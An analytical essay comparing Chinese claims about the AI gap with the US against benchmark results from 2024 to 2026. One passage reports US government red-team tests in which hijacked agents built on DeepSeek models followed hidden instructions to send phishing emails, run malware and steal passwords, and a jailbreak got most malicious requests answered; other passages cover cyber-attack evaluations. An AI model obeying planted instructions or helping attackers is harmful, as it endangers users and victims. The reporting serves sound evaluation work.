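*From Foundation Intelligence to General Intelligence* (Miao, Wang and colleagues, 2024), published in a Chinese automation journal, refers to China's "落后现状" ("current backwardness") in generative AI, lists gaps in computing power, data, algorithms and the wider ecosystem, and proposes remedies. The MIIT institute CCID said in October 2023 that it hoped its review of large models would support higher authorities' decisions.

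Admitting the lag could also be useful with foreign readers. The Global Times opinion piece that did so also accused American politicians of exaggerating the Chinese threat to justify chip restrictions. A country that is visibly behind is a less convincing threat, though the newspaper did not make that argument explicitly.

### Did the lag make the dangers look remote?

Some of the people who admitted the gap were already warning about safety. Zhou told Global Times in February 2024 that attackers once had to know how to program, but a large model could now help anyone who asked. *Adviser urges focus on AI security* (Cui, 2024) reports that in March he urged China to pay more attention to security while it was catching up. Zhang Feng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, called for better safety evaluation of large models and tests of their weaknesses.

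These warnings are a partial objection to Lu's argument because they concerned models that China already had. But Zhou sells security products, and neither man is a regulator. The model counts and the estimates of the gap in months were also of little use for judging danger. An official who knew that China had 478 large models, or that the best of them trailed GPT-4 by a year and a half, could not tell from those figures whether any of them could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

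## Official and state-media accounts of the gap after DeepSeek

DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released the weights of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025. Before then, Chinese officials and advisers mostly discussed how long China would need to catch up with the United States. Afterwards, some prominent figures said China had nearly caught up, while Xi Jinping told officials to face up to the gap. Independent testers have since tested enough Chinese models to show which account was more accurate.

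### R1 and the story of a sudden catch-up

At first the evidence for R1's quality came from DeepSeek itself. Its technical report compared R1 with o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI had released in full in December 2024. R1 scored 79.8 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, against 79.2 for o1, and 71.5 percent on graduate-level science questions, against 75.7 for o1. Anyone with enough computing power could check these figures, whereas readers had to take iFlytek's word when it claimed a year earlier to have beaten GPT-4 Turbo in mathematics.

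China's leadership had noticed DeepSeek before R1 drew worldwide attention to it. On the day R1 came out, Premier Li Qiang met experts and business people to hear opinions on his draft annual work report, and DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, was among them. Li's office must have invited him before R1 was public, so the invitation probably reflected DeepSeek's earlier models.

DeepSeek's R1 cost less to use than similar American models. According to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), DeepSeek was the first Chinese developer to upset global stock markets. Downloads of its models rose by nearly 1,000 percent between January and September 2025.

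Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University, says in China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) that China was two to three years behind the US in large models before DeepSeek. He says the breakthrough cut the gap to "about two to three months".

Both parts of Zhang's claim conflict with the longest independent record, which comes from Epoch AI, an American research group. Epoch combines the results of many benchmarks into a single score for each model. American models have set every high score since 2023, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

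R1 did narrow the gap. Epoch AI gives R1 a score of 139.3, against 134.1 for the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that Anthropic had released three months earlier. OpenAI's o3-mini, released 11 days after R1, scored 141.0, a difference within the margin of error. The four-month minimum gap may well be the one between R1 and the preview of o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. Zhang's figure is easier to defend if one counts from the full version of o1, released only six weeks before R1, and accepts DeepSeek's own scores.

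### What Xi told officials in April 2025

At the Politburo's study session on AI three months after R1, Xi told officials to "正视差距" ("face up to the gap") and redouble their efforts. The official readout praised a leap in China's overall strength in AI, then listed weaknesses in basic theory and key technologies. Xi did not estimate the gap in months or name any model.

Xi probably had chips and basic software in mind at least as much as chatbots, since he called for an independent system of hardware and software at the same session. If so, his remark has held up well. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, compares Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT chip with Nvidia's Rubin R200. At the low precision used for running models, the Huawei chip performs 2 quadrillion operations per second and the Nvidia chip performs 50 quadrillion.

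Xi also had a reason to stress the gap. He wanted ministries to spend heavily on domestic chips, and announcing that the country had caught up would have done little to help. Liu Qingfeng of iFlytek had similarly cited the gap in 2024 when he asked for a national plan. But Xi could have claimed a victory that spring with little downside, and he chose the more cautious line.

### One index, several uses

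Stanford University's annual AI Index is a common reference for all sides because neither the Chinese nor the American government writes it. Its 2025 edition compared models using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. In those ratings, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 9.26 percent in January 2024 and by 1.70 percent in February 2025.

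Summaries of the 2026 edition have differed. In *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a June 2026 discussion among specialists, ChinaFile's editors concluded from it that American companies keep a narrow lead in models and still dominate advanced chips. The Korea Times cited Stanford's work to support the view that China appeared to be erasing the American lead. Both summaries are consistent with a small gap that is shrinking on most tests, but they give readers different impressions of who is ahead.

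According to ChinAI, CAICT's report on AI safety governance cites the Stanford index's comparison of AI with human performance in a passage on "unknown risks", including models' failure to keep to human values. This comparison is more useful for monitoring risk than the gap between Chinese and American models, because an official who wants to know whether a model could replace a skilled attacker needs to compare it with a person.

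Yu Xiaohui, CAICT's former president, has come closest to an official claim of parity. China Daily reports that he told an interviewer Chinese models were "broadly comparable with leading overseas rivals in basic capabilities" and could have an advantage in Chinese. "Basic capabilities" is cautious wording because it leaves out long tasks that use software tools, where testers have found the largest differences.

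### The laboratory heads were less confident

Chinese AI developers were more pessimistic than the newspapers. At a forum in Beijing on 10 January 2026, Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu (now Z.ai), warned listeners who were excited by China's open models that the gap with the United States might be widening. Lin Junyang, who then led Alibaba's Qwen team, estimated a 20 percent chance that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years, and called that estimate optimistic.

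Measurements from that winter support what Tang and Lin said, though both had reason to sound modest because their companies needed chips and money. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, scored 144.6 on Epoch AI's index, below OpenAI's o3 from April and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had reached 154.0 in November. R1 had been much closer to the American models of its day.

A contributor to the ChinaFile discussion made a broader version of the argument in June 2026, saying that Chinese laboratories still depend on Silicon Valley to define the frontier and, to some extent, for models to copy from. When Anthropic treated coding as the path to AI that improves itself, Chinese laboratories began to pursue coding ability too. The contributor thought that both the dependence and the capability gap were growing, citing how few people praised or used DeepSeek's V4. By October, however, its successor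 V4.1 Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, with about 85 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in 30 days. This may reflect the model's low price more than its ability, but it does show that developers find it good enough to use.

### The American evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing body, published an evaluation of DeepSeek's R1, the May update to R1, and V3.1. President Trump's AI Action Plan had required CAISI to evaluate Chinese frontier models. CAISI compared the DeepSeek models on 19 benchmarks with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, the open-weight gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4.

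The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20 percent more. One American model also cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, which contradicted the common view that DeepSeek was cheaper.

In CAISI's tests, agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely than agents built on American frontier models to follow hidden instructions meant to hijack them. In the simulations, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and stole passwords. When testers used a common technique for bypassing safeguards, the same DeepSeek model answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

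CAISI also reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Communist Party narratives as the American models. Of the findings, this is the weakest evidence of danger. Chinese rules require models to respect official positions, so the result was predictable, and an American government body decided what counted as misleading.

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, presented this as a contest between "American vs. adversary AI" and said DeepSeek was far behind. Some of the press adopted his label. SCMP's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) used "adversary AI" in its second sentence.

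Lutnick was right about DeepSeek but wrong to treat it as representative of Chinese AI. DeepSeek released V3.1 two weeks after GPT-5 came out, and Epoch AI scores it at 138.5, well below GPT-5's 150.0. But a Qwen model that Alibaba had released in July scored 145.3. An official in Beijing could fairly object that the Americans had tested the Chinese developer that led last winter and left out the current leader.

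CAISI widened its coverage afterwards. In November 2025 it judged Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, though still behind the leading American ones, and described "growing depth" in China's AI sector. American critics thought this was too little. In June, *Red Lines* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, criticized the Commerce Department for publishing only three assessments of Chinese models, all of them weeks or months late.

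### How a two-month lag becomes eight

The dispute over tests is clearest in the case of DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI (2026) ran its own set of benchmarks and found V4 Pro closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

CAISI estimates every model's ability and every task's difficulty together, so that a model earns more credit for solving tasks that others fail. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when θ = δ. On the published scale, 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of solving a task.

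V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the comparison, scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 75 percent of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93 percent. If DeepSeek's account were right, Opus 4.6 would also succeed about 50 percent of the time.

The individual results show how both sides could be reporting honestly.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
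|---|---|---|---|
| University mathematics contest (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 95% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Difficult hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |

The models are close on the first three tests, partly because the scores are near the maximum. V4 Pro falls far behind on the last two, which CAISI built itself and which do not appear in DeepSeek's report. CAISI has not made PortBench public, so no developer could have trained on its tasks.

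CAISI took some care to be fair. It committed to its overall set of benchmarks in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's own score on the science questions to check that it was running the model correctly. It also reversed its earlier verdict on price, finding V4 Pro more cost-efficient than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks. But CAISI had to estimate V4 Pro's hacking score from a subset of the tasks, and outsiders can't rerun a secret test, so Chinese readers have to trust an agency whose minister calls Chinese models a danger.

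### Wang Lihong's charge of misleading reports

The most senior Chinese reply came at the CAC's press conference on 1 September 2026. According to Global Times, Wang Lihong said under the heading of technological hegemony that some countries use their influence over public opinion to produce misleading test reports on large models and "maliciously discredit" other countries' technology. She added that they use their advantage in training data to promote their own values.

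Wang named no country, report or model, and the account of her remarks gives no example of a wrong result. She was most likely criticizing CAISI's work. By then CAISI had also published assessments of V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. Anthropic's test of GLM-5.3 came later.

Her charge is partly fair as a criticism of how Washington presented the 2025 evaluation, but it gives little reason to doubt the numbers. The British government's AI Security Institute also found that leading Chinese models were behind on cyber tasks, and Chinese state-backed testers had reached similar results. The closed American models had beaten every Chinese one in Shanghai AI Laboratory's attack scenarios, and CAICT had found that Chinese open-source models resisted advanced prompt attacks poorly.

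CAISI has also reported favorable findings about Chinese models, which a campaign to discredit them would probably leave out. It found that GLM-5.2 may be harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models, though GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

Chinese officials could easily have produced a rebuttal if they had evidence for one. CAICT could publish named results for DeepSeek, Qwen and the American models on the same tasks. Because it usually withholds model names, the best-known public figures on the safety of Chinese models are American ones from CAISI.

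### After Mythos

China's official reaction to Claude Mythos was muted at first. Officials had tried and failed to get access to the model, according to a ChinaFile contributor, who described both worry about Chinese defences and new urgency to build similar tools at home. Chinese security contractors admitted that they had nothing comparable.

In September, Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, named Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber as threats to China's infrastructure, implying that the Americans had something China could not match. Semafor's *New Chinese model adds to AI competition* (2026) had reported in August that Z.ai claimed its GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on an important cyber benchmark. Citing that claim would have meant admitting that a Chinese company was giving away the sort of model Chen was warning about.

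The July test results show a small gap by one measure and a large one by another. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes ten attempts by K3 at the simulated 32-step attack on a company network that no model had completed before Mythos Preview. K3 succeeded once, so a Chinese model could complete the attack at least occasionally three months after Anthropic announced Mythos. But K3 completed 17 steps on average, while the most capable American models completed 28.5. The best of them finished the attack in six or seven of ten attempts.

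UK AISI had found a similar pattern in GLM-5.2. On short tasks, the model matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months before it. On long simulated attacks, it matched only Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. The institute considers the long-attack result weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests. It also warned that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had produced some of the largest jumps it had seen, so the recent lag was a poor guide to how soon open models would repeat them.

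### The editorials against slowing down

In mid-September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for moderation in frontier AI development. Chinese state media rejected the idea within days. A Global Times editorial on 13 September called Anthropic's appeal a "Cold War playbook" and said its true aim was to curb China's AI through technological barriers and a monopoly on rules. The next day China Daily described the three calls as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA, a Singaporean news outlet. China Daily compared the proposal to a club that writes its membership rules before it announces the guest list.

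The editorials do not explain how a slowdown would protect an American lead. If the leading American companies slowed down alone, Chinese developers would gain time to catch up, so the lead would be protected only if the slowdown also bound Chinese companies or came with measures that held them back. China Daily's complaint about exclusion partly fills this gap, and there was recent evidence for the suspicion. On 8 September, the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of extracting the abilities of American models by training on their answers, a practice called distillation. American chip controls were also still in force. Even so, the editorials present a guess about motives as an established fact and do not address the companies' stated reason for concern.

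Global Times accepted that loss of control is a real danger and argued that excluding China from innovation would raise the risk. Brian Tse of Concordia AI says in the same CNA article that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but frame and prioritise them differently.

The first editorial appeared on the same Sunday as Chen's article, so state publications were calling American models a grave threat to China's infrastructure while calling an American proposal to slow such models a plot. These positions are consistent if officials think the danger lies in who controls the models. They are harder to reconcile with a fear of the technology itself, because officials who feared it would welcome a slower pace abroad whatever the motive.

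### Three percent

On 9 October, less than a month after warning of American dominance, China Daily reported that the gap between top Chinese and American models had fallen to about 3 percent, the lowest on record. The gap had been 15 percent earlier in the year and 9 percent in May.

The 3 percent figure comes from Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research service. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that it is based on a single set of puzzles and tasks called LiveBench. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and the best Anthropic model 83.4, a difference of 2.8 percent. Only three of the top 15 models were Chinese, and the Bloomberg analyst cautioned that rankings shift. China Daily's opening paragraphs give the figure without naming the test.

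A percentage of this kind cannot be converted into a time lag. In CAISI's table, V4 Pro matches GPT-5.5 on the mathematics contest but trails it by 6 percent on science questions and by 55 percent on hacking challenges. A newspaper can therefore report a small gap or a large one by choosing which result to cite.

By late November the gap had widened again. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a score of 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, a score of 47, which is 28 percent lower. Tom's Hardware reports that the lag could grow to nine months as the United States closes loopholes in chip rentals and its companies make distillation harder. The comparison with October is rough, because Artificial Analysis uses different tests and had recently changed its method. Still, a wider gap is consistent with the fall of Kimi K3, which The Korea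 Times says ranked third in the world on the company's index in July and ninth by mid-September.

The choice of ranking could soon have legal consequences too, because the proposed export controls include a top-ten place as one of their criteria. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth on LiveBench.

### Claims and measurements at three dates

The most recent estimates put the Chinese lag at roughly four to eight months, depending on the subject and the tester.

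| Who measured | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, in five subjects | About 8 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with closed models, on cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | The best open-weight models with the best closed ones, overall | 4 months on average since January |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | GLM-5.3 with closed models, on cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

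The last figure is from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Three of the four rows compare open models with closed ones, which is a fair proxy for comparing China with the United States as long as the leading open models are Chinese. A closed Chinese model could shorten the overall lag that Epoch AI measures, but not lengthen it. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, using outside data, also put the gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, and found that it had narrowed over two years.

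Chinese accounts from the time can be compared with these estimates and the earlier ones. Most came from advisers, academics or state newspapers, since ministers rarely gave a figure for the gap.

| Date | What Chinese speakers said | What independent testers found | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | "More than one year" behind (Xu Jiuping); a year and a half behind GPT-4 (Zhou Hongyi); "neck and neck" in different aspects (Global Times subheading) | A lag of at most 14 months since 2023 | Xu level, Zhou slightly too gloomy, the subheading ahead of the evidence |
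| Early 2025 | Two to three months behind after R1 (Zhang Yaqin, looking back in 2026); "face up to the gap" (Xi Jinping) | Never less than 4 months overall; 6 to 10 months on cyber tasks for open models released from January to September 2025 | Zhang ahead of the evidence, Xi level |
| Late 2026 | "Broadly comparable" (Yu Xiaohui); about 3 percent behind (China Daily); American models as a threat to infrastructure (Chen Yixin) | 4 to 8 months, with larger differences on long and difficult tasks | Yu and China Daily ahead, Chen roughly level |

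The row for early 2024 depends on when the 14-month maximum lag occurred. It probably occurred in spring 2024, because GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and 14 months later is May 2024. If so, the advisers who admitted the gap were accurate to within a few months, although they had no proper test to go by.

Since DeepSeek released R1, optimistic claims about the gap have overstated China's progress by a few months, a smaller error than the debate over them suggests. The choice of measure matters more. State newspapers can accurately report that China's best models match American ones on many tests. Those models lag most in sustained work with software, including cyberattacks, which is the ability that most concerns the officials who monitor risk.

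A lag in months is also more useful to those officials than a percentage because they can use it to estimate when a test must be ready. If Chinese open models trail closed frontier models by four to seven months on cyber tasks, abilities like those of Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, should appear in a downloadable Chinese model between August and November. GLM-5.3 was released in August and fell short of Mythos, and the next generation was due while the Commerce Ministry was still consulting on its controls.

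Even a correct figure for the lag can mislead. CNAS argues that rankings make countries complacent when their lead grows and defeatist when it shrinks, and that governments should ask what a Chinese system can already do. The advice was meant for Americans, but it applies at least as well to Beijing. In July, K3 was far behind the best American models but could still break through a small, weakly defended company network without help.
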